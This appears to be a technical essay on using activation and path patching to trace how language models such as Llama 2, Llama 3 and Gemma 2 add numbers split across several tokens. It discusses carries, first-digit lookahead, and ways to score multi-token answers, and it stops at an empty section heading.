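In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used patching to study the process in Llama 2 7B. They chose words that the tokenizer stores as one token and ran each word both whole and artificially split (for example, "poor" as po·or). To measure success, they compared the state at the last piece with the state of the whole word near the end of the model. They then copied activations from a split that worked, such as po·or, into one that failed, such as err·or.

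These two words share their last piece, so any information that distinguishes them must come from the first. Replacing only the attention output at the last piece, in layer 1 (counting from 0), closed 53% of the gap to a successful reconstruction of "poor". The average similarity to the source word was about 0.43 before patching and 0.95 in a successful run, so closing 53% of the gap brings it to about 0.71. A patch at one position can therefore make much of the change from one word to another without completing it.

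For pairs that share the first piece, such as fo·lder and fo·od, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to bring information about the first piece to the last, where the MLP combines the two. As a control, Busigin and Pinter tried two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". Patching the layer 1 attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for these phrases, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

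The effect passed almost entirely through the heads' value vectors at the first piece. Patching queries, keys or attention patterns had almost no effect, so a path patching search that tested only queries would have missed the process.

### Tokens that share information

Suppose the hundreds digit of 347 is available both at "3" and as a copy at "7". As with pairs of heads, later components may accept either token, need both, or add up their contributions. The table shows idealised effects of patching counterfactual states into the reference run, where 1 is the effect of replacing both:

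| Patched token | Either token is enough | Both tokens are needed | Contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "7" only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The joint effect minus the sum of the single effects is 1, −1 and 0 in the three cases, respectively, so this difference distinguishes them. Which case describes the digits of an operand has to be measured, and the answer could vary between layers.

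Path patching is more likely than activation patching to miss a digit that the model copies to another token. If a researcher uses activation patching on the "3" before the model copies it to the "7", the copy changes too. Path patching freezes the head that makes the copy, so the "7" keeps the reference run's information about the "3", however early the researcher patches.

Busigin and Pinter found a case between the first and third in longer words. For example, ant·ic·ipa·tion and part·ic·ipa·tion differ only in their first piece, so the states at "ic" and "ipa" can differ between the two words only in information from that piece. When they replaced the states at these middle pieces in a successful split with those from a failed one, the reconstruction at the last piece got worse, so the middle pieces help to pass on information about the first.

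Replacing all the middle pieces together reduced the similarity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The joint drop was 1.4 times the sum of the separate drops for four-piece words and 1.6 times for five-piece words. One piece can therefore partly make up for the loss of another, and this effect increased with the number of pieces.

The heads that carried the information also acted jointly. Patching head 27 of layer 1 closed 17% of the gap and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, but patching all three closed 39%. A search with a cut-off of 10% would have kept head 27 and dropped the other two if it tested them without head 27.

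These measurements were made on words. The same tests would work on the digits of an operand, but the results may not hold for numbers. When a word is split, the model can reconstruct a whole-word state it learned in training. Llama 2 never receives 347 as one token, so it has no such state to reconstruct. The meaning of "poor" also doesn't follow from "po" and "or", but a number's value follows directly from its digits, so a model could add two numbers without first combining the digits of each.

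### How the search grows

With two operands of d tokens each, an operator and an equals sign, a prompt has n = 2d + 2 positions. A path from one head to another involves the position where the sender writes and the position where the receiver writes. The second can't be earlier than the first, so the number of ordered pairs is

n(n + 1) / 2 = (d + 1)(2d + 3)

This is an upper limit for each pair of heads. Paths through a receiver's key or value can use all these position pairs, but paths through its query can use only pairs in which both positions are the same.

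| Tokens per operand | Positions | Ordered position pairs | Sets of operand tokens to patch together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 63 |
| 5 | 12 | 78 | 1,023 |
| 10 | 22 | 253 | 1,048,575 |

Going from one token per operand to three raises the number of combinations for the 507,904 pairs of heads in Llama 2 7B from about 5.1 million to 18.3 million. Testing queries, keys and values separately would raise it further.

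A 3.6-fold increase is inconvenient but manageable, especially if the researcher works back from the logits and follows only the strongest heads. The growth in the last column is a greater obstacle. Single-token patches can mislead, so a complete test would patch all 2^(2d) − 1 sets of operand tokens. For three-digit operands, a thorough search is still possible with a few selected heads, but for ten-digit operands the researcher has to assume which tokens belong together.

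### Longer operands in Llama 2 and Gemma 2

The key heads that Zhang and colleagues found with mostly single-digit sums also matter for some longer numbers. Given "281 + 135 =", Llama 2 7B correctly begins its answer with 4, the first digit of 416. Knocking out the key heads changes that digit to 1, and changes the first digit of the answer to "4.2 plus 2.5 equals to" from 6 to 1. Zhang and colleagues cite these examples as evidence that the heads transfer to multi-digit integers and decimals.

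The model could have copied its wrong answer to 281 + 135 from the first digit of 135, but copying wouldn't explain the decimal example, where neither operand contains a 1. The model may instead default to a common first digit when it lacks information about the operands. Its output also begins with 1 in the counterfactual story about Mary's apples and John's tables.

These are individual examples, and they show only the first of several answer digits. They support the claim that the key heads help with longer operands, but they don't show whether those heads carry the 8 and 1 of 281 or whether other heads handle the remaining digits. Knocking out all the key heads at once also doesn't reveal which operand token each head depends on.

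On these longer prompts, heads such as 13.11 still attend mostly to digits of the operands, and Zhang and colleagues mention "1" and "5" in their first example. If that example is the word problem with 12 and 53 bottle caps, as the order of their examples suggests, the head attends to the tens digits of both operands, which mainly determine the first digit of 65. This would fit a model that reads each digit from its own token.

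Split words in Llama 2 behave differently. Busigin and Pinter found that the last piece of a word had enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Most of the key heads for sums are in layer 12 or later. If the model assembled numbers the way it assembles words, the last digit would hold the complete operand well before layer 12, and a head could read it there. This head's preference for the first digit suggests that it doesn't, but attention alone can't establish what it copies.

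Baeumel and colleagues used only three-digit operands in Gemma 2 9B, so that token positions match across prompts. They patched the output of each attention layer at the last position and found that operand information arrives there in layer 28 of 42. In Llama 3 8B, it arrives in layers 15 and 16 of 32. The later arrival in Gemma might reflect extra work to combine the digits, as Kantamneni and Tegmark expected. But the two models differ in much more than their tokenizers, and patching only the last position can't show what happened at the operand positions in earlier layers.

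Bhardia and colleagues likewise compared only numbers of equal length, and Sun separated operands by length. These choices avoid the alignment problem, but a circuit found this way may not apply to other lengths.

### Small models trained to add

Researchers can study digit tokens in much more detail in small transformers trained only on arithmetic. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer model with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. They padded shorter numbers with zeros, so 555 + 445 becomes 00555 + 00445.

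Padding removes two of the problems by giving every prompt the same length and each digit position a fixed place value. The model can learn in training that an operand's first digit is always the ten-thousands digit. A language model that processes numbers of any length can't use this rule.

From the equals sign onward, the heads attend to pairs of digits with the same place value, moving from the largest place to the smallest. To predict the thousands digit, for example, one head attends to the two thousands digits and the other two attend to the hundreds and tens digits, which can affect the result through carries. For sums without carries, knocking out the head that adds the current pair raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while knocking out either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

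Quirke and Barez also replaced the residual stream at each position before "=" with its average, without making the answers worse. They concluded that the model starts calculating only once it has the whole question. But their model has one layer, so no other result was possible. Its heads read the token embeddings at earlier positions, not the outputs of other heads, so nothing it computes at "7" can reach "=". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a deeper model would assemble an operand before adding.

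With more layers, small models do use earlier positions. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 models, mostly with two or three layers, on numbers of up to 15 digits. In a two-layer model for five-digit addition, knockouts had an effect from the first digit of the second operand onward, which is the earliest point where the model can combine a digit from each operand.

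These models seem to assemble pairs of digits, one from each operand, rather than whole operands. In 347 + 231, the state at "2" could therefore also contain the 3 of 347. If the counterfactual were 526 + 412, patching in the state at "4" would then also bring in the 5 of 526. A large effect at a token of the second operand therefore wouldn't show that the patched component carries only the second operand.

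Quirke and colleagues tested one of the resulting circuits, which contained 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit addition model. The model retained 94% of its accuracy when they replaced the other components' values with averages, and 62% when they used values from other prompts. It retained none when they kept random sets of 48 components instead. Their methods included activation patching and path patching, so such a search can work on digit tokens, at least in a small model with numbers of fixed length.

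The same study gives the clearest arithmetic example of shared information. In a six-digit model trained on both addition and subtraction, the proposed circuit retained only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. The search had left out heads that pass on the borrow from lower digits. Patching these heads as a group changed the answer digit in every case, while patching any one of them had almost no effect. Restoring about ten of them to the circuit raised subtraction accuracy to at least 94%. In the eight-digit version, a single head passed on most of the borrow information, so even closely related models can differ in how much a search by single components would miss.

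In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar split by digit in two-layer models. The first layer mostly adds digits with the same place value, and the second handles the carries. The main models are encoders, which have no causal mask, so information about a number's length can reach even its first digit. But small models with a mask split the work in the same way, which suggests that the split doesn't depend on access to later digits.

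Kruthoff calls the evidence for this mechanism in three 7-billion-parameter language models suggestive. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their circuits transfer to large models, and they point to the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a different way to add.

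## Answers of several tokens: carries and the first digit

The sum of two three-digit numbers has three or four digits, so a model that uses one token per digit needs three or four tokens to write it. Llama 3, which groups digits in threes, needs two or three tokens for the sum of two six-digit numbers. Subtraction and division can turn long operands into short answers, as in 347 - 342 = 5, but a sum of positive integers is never shorter than its operands. Researchers looking for an addition circuit with multi-token operands therefore also have to decide which part of the answer to measure.

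### What the first answer token misses

Patching usually measures the token that follows "=", which in a digit-tokenized model is only the first digit of the answer. Suppose the reference prompt is 347 + 231 = 578 and the counterfactual is 312 + 204 = 516. Both answers begin with "5", so the logit difference between them is always zero, and a component that writes the complete sum would appear to have no effect.

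Such pairs are common, because two random sums share their first digit about 39% of the time if a script draws both operands at random from 100 to 999. About 60% of these sums have four digits and begin with 1. The script can discard pairs that share a first digit, but the remaining pairs still test only the first digit. A component that transmits the 7 of 347 would have almost no effect on the measured token, even if the last digit of the answer depends heavily on it.

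### Measuring a single answer token

Stolfo and colleagues avoided the problem by testing LLaMA only on sums with single-digit results. They called it "problematic" to compare the probabilities it gives to longer numbers. Such a probability is a product:

P(578) = P(5) · P(7 | 5) · P(8 | 5, 7)

Each factor comes from a separate forward pass, with one more answer digit in the prompt each time. Restricting results to a single digit leaves only 36 sums of positive numbers. None of them has a carry or a multi-token operand, and all are so common that LLaMA could have memorised them. The late MLP layers may write the results of these sums but not the result of 347 + 231.

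Zhang and colleagues instead supplied the first digit of some answers. In "42 plus 34 is equal to 7", they measured the next token, which should be 6. The counterfactual, "42 nothing 34 is equal to 7", contains the same 7, and the model's top prediction changes to 8. Placing the correct earlier answer tokens in the prompt is called teacher forcing. It makes any digit of a long answer measurable, but each prompt measures only one digit. The last position in this prompt is "7", not "=", so patching there doesn't show how the model would have chosen the 7. The units digit also never depends on a carry. Averaging such prompts with ones like "3 + 5 =", as Zhang and colleagues seem to have done, may mix components that do different jobs.

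A supplied digit can also reveal a carry. Take 147 + 255 = 402 with the 4 already in the prompt. The hundreds digits sum to only 3, so the tens must have passed on a carry. The tens digits sum to 9, so they must have received a carry from the units, and the next answer digit must be 0. The model can therefore find the 0 without using the units digits. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of models that can fill in the digits of an answer in different orders, describes the reverse inference. If the digits in a column sum to 9, an answer digit of 0 means the column passes on a carry, and a 9 means it doesn't.

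Models seem to use the digits they have already written. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that when a model began its answer to 246 + 155 = 401 with a 3 instead of a 4, it tended to write 9 next rather than the correct 0. The resulting 391 is closer to 401 than 301 is. Teacher forcing with the correct 4 would hide this behaviour.

### Different tokenizers, different tasks

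Baeumel and colleagues argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that the main difference between tokenizers for arithmetic is in the output rather than the input. To answer 578, Llama 3 has to produce the whole number in one forward pass, while Gemma 2 has to produce only the 5 and can leave the 7 and 8 to later passes. The two models therefore learn different tasks in training, and a difference between their circuits may reflect the task more than the way they add.

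Their results for Gemma 2 9B fit this argument. They selected digit groups as they had in Llama 3, again without carries or borrows. Operand information reaches "=" at layer 28. From there to the last layer, the hundreds group covers 70% to 90% of the neurons in an average MLP layer, while the tens group is large only in layers 28 to 31. There is no units group because no neuron passed the threshold.

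Swapping the hundreds group between prompts raised the probability of the other prompt's hundreds digit by 87 to 92 percentage points. Baeumel and colleagues call this test "somewhat trivial" because the swap replaces most of each layer. The tens group is more informative. None of these sums has a carry, so the tens digits don't affect the first answer digit, but ruling out a carry requires checking them.

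The "neurons" in these groups are probably coordinates of an MLP layer's output, not its hidden neurons. *The Lookahead Limitation* reports the group sizes alongside the dimension of the layer's output, which is 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. If the same is true of Llama 3 8B, its digit groups cover about 2,500 of the 4,096 output coordinates in each layer. Applying the percentage to hidden neurons instead would give 8,600.

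### Why the first digit can depend on the last

In column addition, let t_i be the sum of the operands' digits in column i, with i = 0 for the units, and let c_i be the carry into that column. The answer digit s_i and the next carry are

s_i = (t_i + c_i) mod 10

c_{i+1} = ⌊(t_i + c_i) / 10⌋

where c_0 = 0 and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. People work from right to left, so they know each carry when they need it. A language model writes the first digit first, and that digit may depend on every later column. For example, 147 + 255 is 402, but 147 + 252 is 399. Changing the last digit of an operand changes the first digit of the answer.

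For two operands, a column can do one of three things:

| Sum of the two digits | Does the column produce a carry? | Share of random digit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Never | 45% |
| 9 | Only if it receives one | 10% |
| 10 to 18 | Always | 45% |

The next column alone determines the carry in 90% of random sums, and the next two columns determine it in 99%. A model can therefore get most first digits right without using any column beyond the next one.

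Measuring the first digit of a three-digit answer makes it hard to find the components that transmit the units digits. If the counterfactual replaces both units digits at random, the correct first digit changes in only about 5% of prompts, because the tens digits must sum to 9 and the carry from the units must also change. The model probably also gets these sums wrong most often, so keeping only correctly answered prompts would remove many of them.

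### Looking one digit ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that language models look exactly one column ahead. For k operands, the largest carry from the units column is c_max = ⌊9k / 10⌋. If t is the sum of the digits in the next column, the model considers two possible carries out of it:

⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + c_max) / 10⌋

If the two possible carries into the hundreds are equal, the model uses that value, and otherwise it picks one at random. For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13 and both possible carries are 1, so the first digit is correctly 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9 and the possible carries are 0 and 1, so the model has a 50% chance of starting with the correct digit, 4.

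With more operands, the carry can be larger and more values of t leave it unsettled. For four operands, every value ending in 7, 8 or 9 does so. The paper's predictions treat every possible value of t as equally likely, although a sum of two digits is more often 9 than 0 or 18. The last column of the table corrects for this by assuming random digits.

| Operands | Largest carry | Predicted first-digit accuracy | With random digits |
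|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 3 | 2 | 92.8% | 90% |
| 4 | 3 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 5 | 77.3% | 75% |
| 8 | 7 | 66.4% | 65% |
| 10 | 9 | 55.5% | 55% |

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann tested Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each number of operands. All four models did much worse with more operands. Baeumel and colleagues describe the prediction as a very precise upper bound on first-digit accuracy for the three models that tokenize numbers digit by digit. The models did worse than predicted with eight or more operands, possibly because such sums are rare in training data.

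With two operands and no worked example in the prompt, first-digit accuracy was 92.2% for Gemma 2 2B, 94.0% for Mistral and 98.8% for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy is above both versions of the supposed limit.

The limit also depends on the assumption that the model guesses at random. With four operands, the units column nearly always produces a carry of at least 1 and hardly ever a carry of 3. A model that looked only one column ahead but always chose the more likely carry would be right about 95% of the time, almost as often as with two operands. So a short lookahead alone can't explain the steep decline. The models must also be guessing badly, or making other mistakes that become more common with more operands.

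### Do the models ignore the units?

A more direct test used 100 two-operand sums for each way a carry can affect the hundreds digit. The table shows how often the models got that digit right.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
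| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% | 100% |

The digit-tokenized models have trouble only when the tens digits sum to 9, as the lookahead account predicts. But they do better on these sums than a model that ignored the units could. Such a model couldn't tell the last two types apart, so its scores on them would always add up to 100%. For example, if it assumed a carry in 77% of cases, it would score 77% on one type and 23% on the other. The actual scores add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B.

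The paper attributes the 94% for Gemma 2 9B to a tendency to add a carry when unsure, but that tendency would have produced a very low score on the last type. All three models must be getting some information about the units, although they mainly use the digits one column ahead.

The evidence from probes has a similar weakness. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann trained linear probes to read each answer digit from the model's state just before it writes the first one. In Gemma 2 9B and Mistral, the probes identified the units digit less than 24% of the time in every layer, and the tens digit notably more often. They take this to mean that the models ignore the units. But guessing would succeed only about 10% of the time, and the first digit depends only on whether the units produce a carry, not on the units digit of the answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes to detect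 carries in three-digit sums, and by layer 19 they were almost 100% accurate for the units, tens and hundreds. Running such probes on Gemma 2 and Mistral would be a better test.

Llama 3 8B got the hundreds digit right in every sum where the tens digits add up to 9. It writes all three digits of the answer as one token, so it has to work out the units before it can answer. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann used six-digit operands to make it write the answer in two tokens, as in 111382 + 111634 = 223016. The last digit of the first answer token, 223, depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds, where the digits add up to 9. Accuracy on this digit dropped sharply for Llama 3 8B. For Llama 3 70B, it was 79% without carries, 67% when the carry started in the hundreds and 48% when it started in the tens.

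The same model can therefore handle a chain of carries within one token but often fails when the chain crosses into an earlier token. The six-digit test doesn't include sums in which the hundreds digits add up to 9 without a carry, so the 48% could reflect either random guessing or a tendency to leave out uncertain carries.

### A causal test of the carry in Gemma 2

The strongest evidence for a lookahead comes from an intervention on the tens group in Gemma 2 9B. The reference prompts were sums without carries, such as 347 + 231 = 578, and the replacement activations came from sums such as 347 + 482 = 829, where 4 + 8 produces a carry. If the group transmits this carry, the first digit should change from 5 to 6.

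Across 200 pairs, swapping the group in layers 28 to 31 lowered the probability of the original digit by 49.6 percentage points and raised the probability of the next higher digit by 48.8. Nearly all the lost probability went to the intended digit, so the result is cleaner than most of the digit swaps in Llama 3. In the example, 6 is not the first digit of either sum, so the swap can't have worked by copying the first digit of the other answer.

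In Llama 3 8B, the equivalent swap mainly changed the tens digit and didn't add the carry to the hundreds. This may be because Llama has to write the tens digit in the same pass as the hundreds digit, whereas Gemma needs the tens column only for its carry when it writes the first digit.

The experiment shows that the tens group transmits a carry that starts in the tens, but it does not show that the model uses only the tens column to determine the carry. A follow-up could take the replacement activations from 347 + 255 = 602 and 342 + 255 = 597. The tens digits sum to 9 in both, but only the first has a carry from the units. If the group represents the tens column alone, both swaps should have the same effect.

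### Longer sums in newer studies

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) looked for carry errors in larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by asking them to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each. Most of Claude's mistakes were "close carry" errors, in which the first wrong digit is off by one and the next column, including any carry into it, adds up to 9 or 10. Most of GPT-5's and Gemini's mistakes came from shifting one number relative to the other.

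The carry errors appear to be largely independent. If a sum has n close carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, it would then get all of them right with probability (1 − p)^n, or about 46% for p = 0.05 and n = 15. Bie and colleagues tested this formula on problems with exactly 15 close carries. The position of the first error often fitted it well, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer errors at the last close carry.

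These results confirm that close carries remain difficult for much larger models, but they don't show that the models look only one column ahead. In nearly half of all close carries, the digits in the next column sum to 8 or 10, so that column alone determines whether there is a carry. A model that looked only one column ahead would make no errors in these cases. Separating them from the cases where the digits sum to 9 would test the hypothesis, but the published counts combine the two.

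Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a different mechanism. In their account, the model estimates a continuous quantity that includes all the lower columns, which they call the carry potential. For the column immediately to the left of columns with digit sums t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, it is

Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …

Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For the first digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 252, Φ is 0.99, so there is no carry. If the model's estimate of Φ is noisy, the model will often confuse these two cases but rarely make a mistake when Φ is 0.5. This would explain why models are unreliable when the tens digits sum to 9 but still do better than chance.

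Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and examined the model's final-layer states as it wrote each answer digit. States with the same digit sum in the current column formed a continuous path ordered by Φ, and errors were concentrated in the gaps between digits.

This ordering doesn't rule out a one-column lookahead. Each column has a tenth of the weight of the one before it, so with random digits, about 99% of the variance in Φ comes from the next column. A model that ignored the columns after that one would produce almost the same picture.

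Three sums would distinguish the accounts better:

| Sum | Digits in the tens column | Φ | One-column lookahead | Noisy carry potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 250 = 390 | 9 | 0.90 | Guesses | Few errors |
| 149 + 250 = 399 | 9 | 0.99 | Guesses | Many errors |
| 150 + 250 = 400 | 10 | 1.00 | No errors | Many errors |

A model that looks only one column ahead can't distinguish the first two sums and should always get the first digit of the third sum right. If the model instead relies on a noisy carry potential, it should do best on the first sum.

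## Ways to extend the search to numbers of several tokens

Path patching can handle numbers of several tokens if the researcher adapts the prompts, the patches or the measure. Each remedy in the table removes one difficulty, so a researcher will usually combine several.

| Remedy | Difficulty it removes | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the number of digits | Positions that don't correspond | The circuit may apply to one length only | Faithfulness drops on other lengths |
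| Patch all tokens of an operand together | Operands that mix two numbers | The effect doesn't show which digit a component carries | The model doesn't give the answer for the new operand |
| Use pairs that differ in one digit | Effects that could come from any digit | Every digit place needs its own pairs | Changing a different digit has the same effect |
| Score the whole answer | Answers that share their first token | Each candidate answer takes another run | The score rises, but the model writes some other number |
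| Search separately for each answer digit | Later digits that go unmeasured | Each digit takes another search | The components don't affect that digit when the model writes the answer unaided |

### Choosing and patching the operands

To fix the number of digits, the researcher only needs to add a filter to the script that generates the prompts. Padding shorter numbers with leading zeros, such as writing 47 as 047, also makes the lengths equal, but pretraining data probably contains few sums written that way, so the researcher should first check the model's accuracy on them.

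To patch a whole operand, the researcher treats its digits as one sender. Suppose the reference is 347 + 231 = 578 and the counterfactual is 526 + 231 = 757. If the patch replaces the full residual state at all three digits of 347, the answer should become 757. If it doesn't, information about 347 had probably moved to later tokens before the patched layer. Repeating the patch at each layer shows where this happens. When patching the second operand, the counterfactual should keep the first operand unchanged, as in 347 + 412 = 759, because the second operand's tokens may already contain information about the first.

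A pair such as 347 + 231 = 578 and 347 + 241 = 588 differs in one input digit and one answer digit, so the search can skip all positions before the changed input digit. A patch also can't create an unrelated operand, because the second operand is either 231 or 241 whether later components read the original digit or the patched one. But two three-digit operands need a pair for each of their six digit places, and carries need further pairs.

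### Keeping positions apart with named spans

Haklay and colleagues identify two errors that automatic searches make when they add up a connection's scores over all positions. A connection that scores +5 at the hundreds digit and −5 at the units digit gets a total of 0, so the search misses it. A connection with a small effect at every position can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, letting opposite signs cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while using a different sample of prompts changed 3.9%.

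Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each connection separately at each position. Within a position, it uses the ordinary gradient estimate. To score a connection from an earlier token to a head, it takes three steps:

1. Replace the head's value vector at the earlier token with the counterfactual one.
2. Recompute the head's output, which changes from z to z\*.
3. Estimate the effect on the measure M as (z\* − z) · ∂M/∂z.

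Applying the same steps to a key or query shows whether a change in attention matters. Since step 2 recomputes the attention weights exactly, saturated attention in that head doesn't distort the estimate, but the way later layers respond still causes errors.

To combine prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into named spans. In sentences about how long an event lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span. The score for a connection from span A to span B is

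score(A → B) = average over prompts of Σ_{i in A} Σ_{j in B} score(i → j)

They build the circuit backwards from the logits. Each step considers the connections that lead into a component already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score. To test the circuit, they translate the spans back into tokens and knock out every connection outside the circuit.

They used 500 prompts for each search and another 500 for evaluation. The tasks were the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, naming a later year in GPT-2 small, and Winobias, a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns, in Llama 3 8B. Their main score is how often the circuit and the full model predict the same token, plotted against circuit size. Circuits with separate positions reached high scores at much smaller sizes, with orders of magnitude fewer connections on the later-year task. However, separating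 positions makes the graph to search larger. It has 25.7 million connections for Llama 3 8B on the Mary and John task, while Sun counts about 1.5 million without positions for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

The later-year task is the closest of these to adding numbers of several tokens, because GPT-2 splits the start year into two tokens, but none of the tasks is a sum. Giving each token its own span worked better for small circuits, while a single span for the year worked better for large ones. Llama 3 8B scored 0% on this task, presumably because the token "17" was never followed by another two-digit token in its training data.

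For sums, a script could label the digits by place. The method requires all prompts to have the same spans in the same order, so a span for the hundreds digit would exclude 47 + 31, which has no hundreds digit. One span for the units digit and another for all the digits before it would work for any operand with at least two digits, though scores within the longer span could cancel again. Because the order is fixed, "347 + 231" and "the sum of 347 and 231" also need separate searches. The two prompts of a pair must still have the same number of tokens, because spans don't align them with each other.

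### Measuring several answer tokens

Sun proposes two ways to extend attribution patching to longer answers. Next-token patching uses teacher forcing and adds up the KL divergence at each answer token. If p is the prompt, t_i the i-th answer token, and P and P\* the probabilities before and after patching, the measure is

N = Σ_i KL( P(t_i | p, correct t_1 … t_{i−1}) ‖ P\*(t_i | p, correct t_1 … t_{i−1}) )

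Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of complete answers:

J = KL( P(t_1 … t_n | p) ‖ P\*(t_1 … t_n | p) )

Unlike N, J also covers answers that start with a wrong digit. Suppose the unpatched model starts with the correct digit, 5, 90% of the time and with 6 the other 10%. If patching changes the distribution of the second digit by 0.1 after a 5 and by 1.0 after a 6, that digit adds 0.1 to N but 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19 to J.

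For a three-digit answer, one patched run gives all the terms of N. Computing J exactly requires the next-token probabilities after 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 different beginnings, even if the model writes only digits. Sun notes that J has to be approximated, and uses N for the experiments on sums.

These experiments did test arithmetic with split operands. Sun gave Gemma 2 2B sums with one to eight digits per operand and three solved examples in each prompt. Both prompts in a pair had the same operand lengths. Sun then compared the 64 combinations of lengths by the rank correlation between their connection scores. At a threshold of 0.6, they formed roughly five groups:

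- operands of equal length
- operands whose lengths differ by one
- a longer first operand
- a longer second operand
- a second operand of one digit

At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 circuits belonged to one group, so they probably share many important components. Accuracy also depended on the order of the operands, and in some cases was more than 20 percentage points higher when the longer operand came first.

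A circuit found on operands of equal length may therefore not apply when the lengths differ. But the correlations cover every connection in the model, most of which are probably unimportant, so some of the differences could be noise. Comparing two samples with the same operand lengths would show how much of the difference noise can explain. Sun also didn't separate the connections by position or measure any circuit's faithfulness. Combining Sun's measure with the spans of Haklay and colleagues would separate the connections by position, but neither study tried this.

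The summed log-probability can compare two specific answers, whereas KL divergence doesn't show which answer became more likely. The alternative should be the answer that a successful patch would produce, which isn't always the counterfactual prompt's answer. For example, if a component transmits only the carry, patching it from 347 + 235 = 582 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 588, because the carry raises the tens digit from 7 to 8 and the units digit stays 8. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, likewise compares the correct answer with one that differs only in the target digit.

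The score for this example is S = ln P(588) − ln P(578). Both answers begin with 5, so P(5) cancels:

S = [ln P(8 | 5) − ln P(7 | 5)] + [ln P(8 | 5, 8) − ln P(8 | 5, 7)]

A patch that adds 2 to the first bracket raises S by making 8 more likely as the tens digit. But S also rises by about 2 if a patch only makes the model worse at predicting the units digit, so that P(8 | 5, 7) falls from 0.90 to 0.12. Researchers should therefore report the terms of S separately and check what the patched model writes. Yan's rule of counting only exact matches as successes works for answers of any length.

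A separate search for each digit keeps only the term for that digit. The prompt ends in "=" for the hundreds, in "5" for the tens and in "57" for the units. If the patch covers answer positions, both prompts must contain the same supplied digits, or an effect could come from those digits instead of the operands. Supplied digits can also reveal a carry or hide an earlier mistake, so the researcher should repeat the most important patches while the model writes the whole answer.

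### Patching studies from 2026

No study from 2026 appears to have used path patching to trace a sum with operands of several tokens. Bhardia and colleagues came close by studying comparisons of four-digit numbers. Two other studies tested carries with activation patching.

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. They padded the numbers with zeros and put a space token between digits. The best model got 89% of the products right, compared with 1% for a model trained without the spaces. The model predicts each answer digit at the space before it, so the researchers could patch each column at its own position.

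One experiment used pairs of multiplication problems whose digit products gave the same or nearly the same sum in the target column, but whose incoming carries differed. A patch that transfers the carry should then change the answer digit to a known value. For one middle column, patching the position that predicts the digit produced that value in 46% of cases after the third of the model's six layers, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. In a check on another column with every layer patched, matching the column sums raised the success rate from about 10% to between 85% and 95%.

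For the next column to the left, the carry first had an effect at the position that predicts the digit to the left of that column, and only later at the position that predicts the column's own digit. A search limited to one position would miss this step. Satariyan and colleagues didn't identify the heads that move the carry. They also point out that a successful patch could transfer the column's total including the carry, rather than the carry alone.

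Dalton studied sums in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, but patched the model's written reasoning instead of the operand tokens. The main test used 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column. Dalton replaced the layer 27 states of the eight tokens just before the calculation for that column, but the model never produced the complete expected answer. An intervention trained to find and swap the part of the state that holds the carry worked in 12.5% of cases for the final model and 1.6% for an earlier checkpoint.

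In an exploratory test on 15 naturally generated pairs, the layer 27 patches moved the log-probability of the expected digit, relative to the original one, by 0.21 to 0.38. The equivalent change for the whole answer was only 0.02 to 0.10, so measuring the target digit alone would have made the patches look more successful. These results don't rule out a usable carry in Olmo 3, since the earlier reasoning may state the carry in words, which later layers could still read.

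### A worked search for one carry

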